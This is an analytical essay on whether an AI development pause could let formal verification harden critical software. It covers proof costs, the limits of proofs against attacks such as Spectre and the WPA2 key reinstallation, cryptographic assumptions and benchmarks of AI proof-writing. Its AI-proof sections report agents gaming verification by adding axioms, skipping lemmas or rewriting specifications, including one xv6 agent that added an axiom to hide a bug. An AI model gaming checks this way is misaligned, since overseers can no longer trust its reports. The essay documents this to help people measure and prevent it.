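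Engineers save the most effort by leaving most of the code unverified. In a system built around a small core that confines everything else, they can skip verifying a driver if a fault in it cannot spread. Splitting a program also reduces effort under the square law. If engineers divide it into *k* equal parts with independent proofs, each part takes 1/*k*² of the effort needed for the whole, so all the parts together take 1/*k*. With 10 parts, the total falls by 90%.

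HACMS and Amazon both relied on a small verified core, and this approach is the main reason to think that verification could matter for large systems. However, engineers have to redesign the system so that its parts really are separate, and an attacker who takes over an unverified part still controls whatever that part is allowed to access. For example, a verified kernel can keep a hijacked database from interfering with the program next to it, but the attacker can still read the database.

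### What a pause could deliver at these rates

A 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000. Suppose 500 of them worked full-time on infrastructure during a pause, at seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 7,500 lines. The table shows how much code they could verify as separate components of seL4's size, and how large a single program they could verify if the square law holds.

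| Length of pause | Person-years | Code in separate small components | Largest single program under the square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 340,000 lines | 51,000 lines |
| 5 years | 2,500 | 1.7 million lines | 113,000 lines |
| 20 years | 10,000 | 6.8 million lines | 226,000 lines |

The one-year row is too optimistic. A team of 500 people cannot finish in a year what a small team did over several, because parts of the work have to happen in order and recruits have to learn the code first. In one year, people could realistically write specifications, extend existing proofs and perhaps rebuild one simple device. Amazon's team added about 70,000 lines of models and proofs in six months, but it already had a working system and its own tools. The first HACMS quadcopter took 16 months.

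HACMS lasted about five years and started with seL4 and CompCert already finished. With several teams working in parallel, a five-year pause could plausibly produce verified kernels, hypervisors and cryptographic libraries for the main types of processor, along with a few complete systems built around them. Under the square law, even KVM, the 150,000-line hypervisor inside Linux, would be too large to verify as a single program in that time.

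A 20-year pause would leave time to train far more specialists and to verify file systems, network software and many drivers on top of those cores. It would still be too short to verify Linux as it stands, which would take the original 500 people about 117 years even at the linear rate. If people had to write all the proofs, researchers would have to focus on small cores and the systems that engineers can rebuild around them during a pause of any length now under discussion.

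## What a proof leaves unprotected

Even if a pause produced every verified kernel, hypervisor and cryptographic library that those estimates allow, attackers would still get into some of the machines running them. A proof shows that a mathematical model of a system has a written list of properties, and a real machine can fail in ways that neither covers. Such failures are well documented, including several in systems that had proofs.

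### Ideal integers and machine integers

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), and the Java library used much the same method. It computed the middle position as

mid = (low + high) / 2.

In mathematics, mid always lies between low and high. But an ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion, their sum wraps round to about −1.6 billion, and the program tries to read entry number −797,483,648. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the library routine and had once attended Bentley's lectures, reported in 2006 that the bug had been there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Computing mid as low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the overflow.

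Bentley's proof was mathematically correct. A prover that models 32-bit arithmetic would fail at the step that requires mid to lie between low and high, and the proofs about seL4 do use machine arithmetic. So engineers know how to close this gap with a longer proof, but they can't close every gap of this kind, because any model of a machine leaves something out.

### Bugs around the verified code

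In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in some defined sense. The researchers read the code and specifications, listed the proofs' assumptions, and tested whether they held.

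"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs in three such systems. Some made servers crash, and others made them return wrong results to clients. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. One proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the real network could.

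The researchers spent more than eight months on this and found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves. That is good evidence for the proofs, but it also suggests that a capable attacker would look first at the boundaries around the verified code. Testing those boundaries takes fairly little effort, since a toolkit the team built for the purpose could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A pause would therefore be poorly used if it funded proofs but neglected testing.

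### A Wi-Fi attack that the specification left out

When a phone joins a WPA2 Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that neither side can be an impostor. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to decrypt the traffic without learning the key.

The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message, and then sends the fourth. An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message. The access point concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again, so the phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter. The key and the counter together determine a string of bits *s*, which the phone combines with each packet by exclusive-or (⊕). After the reset, two different packets *p*₁ and *p*₂ use the same string:

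(*p*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂.

The string cancels out, so an attacker who can guess one packet, which is often easy, can work out the other. Even worse, some versions of Android and Linux installed a key made entirely of zeros.

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack did not contradict the 2005 proof, because the key stayed secret and the proof did not cover how often a phone may install it. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a more detailed model, which included key installation, and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack. People can fix a specification once they know what is missing, but in this case nobody published the problem for twelve years. More reviewers might shorten such a wait, but nobody can say by how much.

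### Leaks from the hardware

In January 2018, several groups of researchers disclosed an attack called Spectre, which works on most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which way a branch in the program will go and starts on the instructions there. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results. Consider two lines of code that look safe:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[data[x] * 4096]
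```

The attacker first runs this many times with a valid *x*, so that the processor predicts that the condition will hold. Then the attacker supplies an *x* far beyond the end of the data. While the processor is still checking the condition, it reads a secret byte from out of bounds and uses it to choose which part of the table to load. When the check fails, it discards *y*, but that part of the table stays in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. The attacker can then work out the byte by timing how long each part of the table takes to read.

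According to the architecture's specification, the out-of-bounds read never happened, so a proof that the code is memory-safe stays true even though the secret leaks. The same attack can bypass HACL\*'s guarantee that secrets do not affect which addresses the code uses, because the guarantee covers only the instructions the program officially executes. seL4's confidentiality proof explicitly excludes timing.

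Researchers have since begun to specify what a processor may reveal while it runs instructions it predicts will be needed, which would let a formal model cover Spectre. Other attacks exploit the physics of the hardware. In Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. Omohundro raised this example in the 2024 discussion of his project list, and he thought a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

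### People and physical access

In July 2020, callers pretending to be from Twitter's IT department persuaded employees to type their passwords into a fake login page. The callers then used Twitter's support tools to take over well-known accounts and post a bitcoin scam from 45 of them. Even if Twitter had proved that only authorized staff could reset an account, the callers could have done this without violating the theorem, because they were logged in as authorized staff.

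An attacker with physical access to the machine has further options. In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton showed that memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and for much longer when cold. They cooled chips to about −50°C by spraying them with an upside-down can of compressed air, and under 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes. Enough data survived to recover the keys of several popular disk-encryption products. The rules of HACMS excluded hardware attacks, so its results don't cover them. Omohundro's tamper-sensing hardware is meant to counter physical attacks, but its guarantee would depend on the sensors detecting whatever the attacker does.

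### The record of provable security

Cryptographers have been writing security proofs since the 1980s, so their field offers the best evidence of how such proofs hold up over time. Some were wrong. In 2004, Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method for encrypting messages so that the recipient can also detect tampering, along with a proof of its security. It became an international standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a gap in the proof and used it to forge messages. Others soon extended the attack to decrypt messages as well.

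Machine checking should catch most errors of that sort, but it helps less when the definition is wrong. In 1979, Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman designed a way to play poker by telephone. Each card is a number *M*, and a player encrypts it as *M*ᵏ mod *p*, where *p* is a large prime and *k* is a secret odd number. Recovering *M* looks very hard. But raising a number to an odd power does not change whether it is a perfect square modulo *p*, and anyone can test for that. Each encrypted card therefore reveals one bit, which *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) calls more than enough to win at poker. Richard Lipton's discovery of the leak influenced Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who later defined semantic security. It requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents, not just that it be hard to decrypt in full.

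A good definition of security can still leave out what the attacker does. A 2002 proof about SSH, the standard way to log in to remote servers, assumed that each encrypted packet arrives whole. In practice, data arrives in pieces, and the server decrypts a packet's length first to determine how much more data to expect. In 2009, Martin Albrecht and colleagues put an intercepted piece of ciphertext where the length should be and counted how many bytes the server accepted before it returned an error. Each attempt had a one in 2¹⁸ chance of recovering 32 bits of the original message from that count.

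Finally, the hardness assumption may be false even if the proof and the definition are right. SIKE, a scheme intended to withstand quantum computers, had survived years of review by the US standards agency, NIST, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core for the smallest version. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack, found with Claude, on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. According to Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, breaking HAWK-512 was supposed to take about 2¹²⁸ steps and now takes at most 2¹⁰⁸, which is a million times fewer but still too many to be practical. The designers withdrew HAWK, and Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, takes this as a sign that the evaluation process works.

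A correct proof can also lose its value if the assumption behind it weakens. Ring-LWE, a family of problems behind much of the new cryptography, amounts to solving linear equations that contain small random errors. A 2012 paper proved it at least as hard as certain problems on ideal lattices, which are highly symmetrical grids of points in many dimensions. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that attacks have since weakened ideal lattices so badly that no expert would recommend relying on them. If he is right, the proof is still correct but no longer gives a reason to trust ring-LWE, although ring-LWE itself is not necessarily broken.

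Security proofs are still useful. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a 2007 defence of the field, credits formal analysis with general design rules that practitioners now follow, such as randomizing public-key encryption so that the same message never encrypts the same way twice. Aumasson also expects language models to find errors in security proofs, which may reduce the number of wrong ones. For a pause, the mixed record matters mainly because it takes time to find out that a definition is wrong, and adding staff for a year may not speed that up as much as it speeds up writing proofs.

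### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The biggest hardness assumption to fall so far fell in October 2026. In the problem 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each condition involving three of them, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies the whole list. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that beats this for every *c*, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) sets out, the running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

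2^(*C* · *n* · *g*(*n*)),  where *g*(*n*) = log log *n* / √(log *n*)

and *C* is a constant that the proof does not pin down.

As *n* grows, *g*(*n*) shrinks to zero, which refutes the hypothesis. But it shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. The algorithm's guarantee beats brute force only when *C* · *g*(*n*) is below 1. If *C* is 2, the product stays below 1 from around 10³² variables, and if *C* is 3, from around 10¹²⁵, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) derives a related bound for the same algorithm and puts the crossover at about 10²³⁹⁰ variables, even with a constant of one. Researchers have begun to lower such figures, as *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) does for the rival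 algorithm, but the figures still need to fall much further.

A cipher adds a second obstacle. AES-128, which encrypts much of the world's data, has a 128-bit key, so trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ attempts. To attack it through 3-SAT, an attacker would write the cipher out as a circuit, with a variable for the output of each logic gate, or very roughly 30,000 variables. Even if *C* were 1, the new algorithm would be guaranteed to finish only within about 2²²⁰⁰⁰ steps. Brute force is far faster because the key determines every other variable in the circuit, so only 128 of the 30,000 need guessing, whereas the new algorithm's running time depends on all of them. To beat brute force, it would have to cut the exponent to less than half a percent of the number of variables.

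The refutation also implies little about other hard problems. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) call the new algorithms "slightly subexponential" and show that a weaker, still plausible hypothesis can replace the old one in many arguments. Whether P equals NP, roughly whether every puzzle with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve, remains open. Fortnow adds in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

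Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a key, is more vulnerable. Cryptographers had long valued elliptic curves because the best general attack by an ordinary computer took exponential time. Within days of the refutation, researchers in Bochum released a subexponential algorithm, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. This weakens theoretical confidence in the curves but need not make them unsafe in practice. RSA has had a subexponential attack for decades, and its users choose longer keys to compensate. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, extends the method to some lattice problems. It concludes that the input sizes involved are too large to specify a point at which the attack would win.

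Anthropic separately found a quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of NIST's main new standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. They expect improvements but don't know whether these will ever reach practical sizes. They also report that Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

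Worse findings may remain unpublished. In early December, America's National Security Agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the warning to private findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Government agencies nevertheless said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*).

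CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, gives similar advice, though his company builds on hash functions, one of the alternatives to lattices. The products of a pause might not keep their value, because a theorem about a library's code lasts as long as the code does, but people can suddenly lose confidence in the scheme that the library implements. AI makes that more likely. A pause on stronger models would somewhat slow the discovery of new attacks, but the model that found the attack on HAWK already exists.

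### Wei Dai's objection and Omohundro's reply

Wei Dai, who wrote the widely used cryptographic library Crypto++, had this sort of history in mind when he questioned Omohundro's programme in 2024. He feared that someone would prove a design safe, and that either the proof or its definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers still make both mistakes. They needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than safety, and Dai did not expect AI developers to have as long. He asked Omohundro whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible to define AI-driven attacks precisely in the near future.

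Omohundro did not dispute the record, but replied that voting, banking and communications were already vulnerable and that AI-driven attacks would come too fast for anything but automated defences. He argued that attackers would get round the rules of those defences unless the rules were formal and proven, so people should start by working out which classes of attack to prove things about. When Dai complained that this was far less ambitious than making superhuman AI safe, Omohundro called it a first stage that everything else depended on.

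The reply works better for infrastructure than for the programme as a whole, because specifying that one program cannot write to another's memory doesn't require a definition of human welfare. But Dai's point still applies to anything new. The definitions behind seL4 and HACL\* have had years of criticism, while new ones written in the first months of a pause would have had none.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

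Zac Hatfield-Dodds turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, although he supports the research. He thinks safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology, so no proof about a component can guarantee it. As an example, he challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous work without blocking legitimate research on biological risks. He would rather combine formal verification with testing and whatever else works.

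He also offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would have made Goldhaber and Omohundro's unpickable lock by the end of 2026. A co-author of the paper accepted. They agreed that there must be at least three working copies of the lock, and they named an arbiter.

Even in this small project, terms are hard to define. One reader asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable teeth would count as a lock pick. Omohundro answered that any security claim holds only against a stated class of attackers. He prefers a design that separates the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker who probes the keyhole learns nothing about the right shape.

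The bet ends within weeks, and Hatfield-Dodds looks likely to win. His opponent had put his own chances below 10% but did not concede then, because he was unsure how much AI help alone might achieve. A win by default would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

### Classes of attack that a proof can remove

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a verified kernel does not make a hospital safe. But a proof can rule out an entire category of flaws that attackers could use to get in, including flaws nobody has found yet. The table lists categories where existing proofs already do this, along with what an attacker could try next.

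| Attack | Property that rules it out | What is left to try |
|---|---|---|
| Overflowing a buffer or using memory after its release | The code only touches memory that it owns | Unverified code in the same program, or hardware faults such as Rowhammer |
| Hijacking one program and spreading to its neighbours | The kernel enforces isolation | Whatever the hijacked program may legitimately reach, and timing leaks |
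| Sending a malformed message that crashes or takes over the receiver | The receiver rejects every message that does not fit the format | A well-formed message from a stolen account |
| Forging messages or posing as someone else | The protocol authenticates both sides in every possible exchange | Steps missing from the model, as with WPA2, or a broken hardness assumption |
| Working out a key from how long the code takes | Branches and memory addresses do not depend on the key | Spectre, or measuring the chip's power use |
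| Exploiting a bug that the compiler introduced | The machine code behaves as the source does | Mistakes in the source code or the processor |

The first row matters most if memory-safety errors account for 70% of vulnerabilities. It is also the row where proofs have the strongest alternative, since a memory-safe language prevents most of these errors with far less work. The case for using a pause to work on proofs therefore depends more on the other rows, especially isolation. In HACMS, the attackers began with full control of the Linux compartment and still could not disturb the flight. A memory-safe camera application would not have stopped them, because they already controlled the operating system underneath it.

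## How AI proof-writing changes the timing of a pause

The estimates of what a pause could deliver were based on people writing all the proofs. AI models can now write most of them, so researchers may need far less time than seL4's history suggests. But supporters of a pause want to hold back the technology most likely to make formal verification less laborious, so they have to decide whether to pause it before or after it gets better at proofs.

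### From a specification to an accepted proof

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested AI agents on whole software projects, one of which keeps the accounts of a small bank. One of the bank's specifications, put into words, is:

```
for every account id and every ledger:
    if the ledger has no account with that id,
    then after createAccount, getBalance for that id is 0
```

An agent that writes verified code works roughly like this:

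1. A person or a model drafts the specification. For the 30 Vero projects that came from Python, a model drafted it in English, a person reviewed it, and a model translated it into Lean.
2. The agent writes the code. Here, createAccount might add an entry with a balance of 0 to the end of a list.
3. The agent writes a proof and runs Lean on it.
4. Lean reports what it cannot accept. Suppose getBalance returns the first entry with the right id. The proof then needs the fact that no earlier entry has the same id, and Lean displays this as an unproved goal.
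5. The agent repairs the proof. It might add a lemma, a smaller theorem that helps with the main one, saying that if the ledger has no account with that id, no entry in the list has it. Then it runs Lean again.

The agent keeps repairing and checking until Lean accepts everything or the budget runs out. Sometimes no repair works, because the code is wrong or because no code could meet the specification.

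Nobody has to trust the agent's proof, because the proof assistant's kernel rejects invalid ones. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that the only doubt is whether the model can find a valid proof. But an agent can try to cheat by telling the proof assistant to take a theorem for granted, leaving out a hard lemma, adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or rewriting the specification. Ye and colleagues therefore copied only the permitted parts of each agent's work into a fresh project and allowed only a short list of axioms. Proofs rejected as cheating accounted for 14% of the specifications that their strongest agent failed to prove.

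None of this protects against a bad specification. On its own, the bank's specification would accept a createAccount that deletes everybody else's account. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how misleading a checker's approval can be. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun another team's method on 164 simple programming problems, ten times each. The method uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1% of the attempts. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" line, so Dafny had proved nothing about their results. Only 1.9% had an "ensures" line that referred to the separate specification. The example in the method's prompt has no "ensures" line either, so the main fault lies with counting acceptance as success, not with the model.

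Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires the link to the specification, yet 11% to 15% of the programs it verified failed hidden tests. A weak specification can cause this. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass verification.

Specifications also tend to leave out speed. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy a specification with code that takes exponential time. AI can help find some faults in specifications. When Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. But no such proof can establish that a specification describes what people wanted.

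### Test results in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 benchmark tested whether off-the-shelf models could write code with a proof for more than 12,000 specifications. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives the success rates as 82%, 44% and 27% in three languages, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) confirms that the lowest was for Lean. In March 2026, *WybeCoder* reported that GPT-5 solved 64.6% of Verina, a set of single-function tasks in Lean, with 16 agents working on each problem.

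By October, agents could solve almost all the tasks in some tests. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) used 100 of the 500 tasks in VeriSoftBench, which come from open-source verification projects. Agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of them. One of the weaker set-ups solved 70 tasks for $33, or about 47 cents each. The other 400 tasks may be harder.

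Vero is a much more demanding test. It has 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and an agent has 90 minutes to write a project's code and prove all of that project's specifications. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but those it missed usually depended on a few shared invariants that it never found. The agents also settled on their code early and kept struggling with the proofs instead of rewriting the code to make it easier to verify.

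A kernel is much more like a Vero project than like a single function, so Vero is the better guide to what a pause could achieve. But Vero's 90-minute limit understates what agents can do, because anyone using them to verify a kernel would let them work for longer.

AI has also verified software that people use. According to Ammann, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

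### A Unix kernel in 102 days

The best evidence about a whole system comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has a file system, runs on several processor cores at once and recovers from power failures. It was not designed for verification, and the researchers changed little apart from fixing bugs.

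The main theorem describes what a user can see. If someone types `echo hello world`, the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, regardless of how the cores interleave their work or when the power fails. The theorem covers the compiled program, so users do not need to trust the compiler.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
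| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Labour, including tools | about 20 person-years | about 0.6 person-years, if two people worked full-time |
| Labour per thousand lines | 2.7 person-years | 0.08 person-years |
| Processor cores | one | eight |

That is about 30 times less labour per line. AI does not explain the whole reduction, because the researchers could also use a mathematical model of the processor and a logic for concurrent programs that the seL4 team did not have. The researchers spent under $3,000 on Claude subscriptions and also paid to rent some cloud machines.

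The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One of them could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after a new one had started. Another had gone unnoticed because people tested xv6 only on an emulator whose default settings differ from the official processor specification.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still typed 6,058 prompts. Most were as short as "finish the consoleintr proof", but some were long instructions about how to organize the proof. The agents were good at proving clearly stated theorems but bad at choosing abstractions. In the file system, they reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The researchers then threw the work away and started again with a more precise request, because they had not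 fully understood the problem themselves.

Some failures were more worrying. One agent missed a bug in the kernel, changed the code and added an axiom to make its proof pass. Near the end, the researchers asked whether all the subprojects were complete, expecting a yes. An agent answered that the theorem about surviving a crash was empty, because it assumed that the machine restarted with a new disk. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

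Reviewers need to read only what the main theorem's wording depends on: 4,627 lines of definitions and 21,212 lines describing the processor. That is a lot of reading, but far less than 1.6 million lines. They don't have to check all of the proof's specifications for individual functions and the definitions those use, which run to about 85,000 lines, because if one of them were wrong in a way that matters, the main theorem would not follow.

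Agents also kept the proof up to date. Whenever the researchers changed xv6, addresses moved throughout the compiled program and many proofs broke. This happened 26 times, and the typical repair took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. If maintenance continues to take this little work, proofs written during a pause are less likely to become outdated as programmers change their code.

The theorem does not establish noninterference, so one program might still learn another's secrets. It also does not guarantee that the system ever responds.

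Under the square law, proving KVM, the 150,000-line hypervisor, would take about 280 person-years at xv6's rate, compared with 4,400 at seL4's. On paper, 500 specialists could finish in seven months, whereas under the earlier estimate the proof would take longer than a five-year pause. Linux would still take about 3,400 person-years if effort grows in proportion to the code, and 20 million under the square law. These figures extrapolate from one project by two experts, and the agents might not be able to maintain consistency across a proof 20 times larger.

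### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of scale

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, about 85 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

People could check the proof within a day. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without an error and found that the main theorems assumed only Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An independently written proof-checking kernel accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. After two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, the Lean and Mathlib communities then certified the result (*Lean verification of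 the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

So the length of an AI-written proof need not be an obstacle, and it is also a poor measure of difficulty. When an agent translated the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, the proof became about half as long and took a fifth of the time to check.

Stating what to prove is also harder for software. Experts agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, and it will never need an update. The statement about xv6 takes thousands of lines, and part of it has to match physical machines. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, they found 35 discrepancies. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) also warns that success in formal mathematics need not carry over to programs, which come with explicit specifications and subtle side conditions.

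Even in mathematics, people have to check what a proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code did not state the paper's main result (quoted from the post in theHigherGeometer 2026), though OpenAI had never said that it did.

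Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think this whole approach is a mistake. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued against program verification on the grounds that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's papers, which they call "industrial pollution" because so many unreadable proofs use up mathematicians' limited attention.

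The objection is weaker for infrastructure, because a hospital needs only a kernel that works, while a mathematician usually wants to know why a theorem is true. Checkers can be wrong, and Xena mentions a bug in Lean that undermined its soundness, but running several independent checkers makes it much less likely that a false proof gets through. DeMillo and Lipton's point about attention applies much better to specifications, since somebody still has to read and understand those 4,627 lines about xv6.

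### What ARIA and Galois think is missing

Two organizations are trying to make this kind of work routine. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started its £59m Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

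In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the programme. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA dropped its plan to fine-tune specialized models and moved the money into tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme's demonstrations will focus on cybersecurity, where it considers the need most urgent.

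Ammann thinks proof tools are badly suited to AI because they were designed for people. Proof assistants store proofs as text files, which are hard for many agents to edit at once. She wants a shared database that stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and rechecks only what a change affects. ARIA is also funding a common mathematical language for systems that mix software with physical processes, such as a power grid.

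People also lack a way to keep up with AI proof-writing. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people write specifications and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such tools should catch problems like the empty crash theorem in xv6. ARIA also lists as an open question how much help researchers can get from models that may become less reliable or harder to steer.

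*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, argues that defenders will lose if they only race attackers to find flaws. Galois would first build better benchmarks for AI-written proofs ("Measure"), then join today's fragmented tools into one system that works across languages and layers ("Hone"), and then verify critical systems, including the infrastructure that runs AI ("Protect"). It describes a proof of correctness as "the last patch you need", which goes too far, because people still had to patch their phones even though the WPA2 proof was correct.

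The benchmarks could help determine when a pause would be most useful. Galois wants them to show which kinds of verification improve simply because models get bigger and which need better tools or training. Pausing would delay progress on the first kind, but people could keep building better tools during the pause.

### Pausing early, late or not at all

The main objection to an early pause, and to the 2023 proposals, is that safety research stagnates without stronger models. Critics say alignment researchers produced mostly theory of little use before 2020, when they had no general-purpose models to study.

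During a pause, verification researchers could still study kernels, but they would not get stronger AI models to help them write proofs. A pause from 2023 until now would have given them more than three years, but they would have worked at close to the pace of the seL4 verification, without the agents that verified xv6. The added time would not have made up for the slower proof-writing.

Supporters of an early pause can reply that existing models may stay in use, and that people have not yet got the most out of them. Researchers have improved results in several ways without a new model. In Vero, GPT-5.5 completed two projects at its default effort and 27 at its highest. On the VeriSoftBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70 with one piece of agent software and 100 with another. In *WybeCoder*, combining two styles of verification raised scores on Verina from 15% to 55% at small budgets, and results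 kept improving as agents got more computing time. The xv6 agents also did better once the researchers put each function's specification and proof in separate files and had agents review one another's designs.

Whether AI could keep writing proofs during a pause depends on the pause's rules. Running GPT-5.5 at full effort on thousands of projects takes a lot of compute, so a pause that shut down data centres would also stop the proofs. Training an existing model further on proofs is a borderline case, because it might also make the model better at other things.

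Models frozen by a pause would keep their weaknesses. Today's agents need experts to choose abstractions and to work out which part of a concurrent program may change which data. Few people can do this, so the shortage of experts would probably limit progress during an early pause more than the models would.

Stronger models might do more of that work, which is a reason to pause later. Many people who want a late pause prefer a conditional one. Companies would stop when tests showed that a model was close to being dangerous, for example if it could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers. They would continue only after showing that the danger was under control. Safety researchers would then have better models to work with during the pause. More people might also support a conditional pause, because nobody would have to give up anything today, and clearer evidence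 of danger might make it last longer. The tests might miss the danger, though companies could reduce this risk by setting the threshold low.

A late pause works for proofs only if models become useful enough before they become too dangerous. Models may reach both points at about the same time, because a model that can reason about every path through a kernel is also likely to be good at finding the one that lets an attacker in. In the earlier inequality, waiting for better models shortens *T* but also uses up some of *D*.

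It would also be hard to tell when models had become good enough. The VeriSoftBench tasks suggested in October that they already were, while Vero suggested in August that they were not. A better trigger would be a proof about a real system, such as a proof that a full-size commercial hypervisor keeps its customers' data separate.

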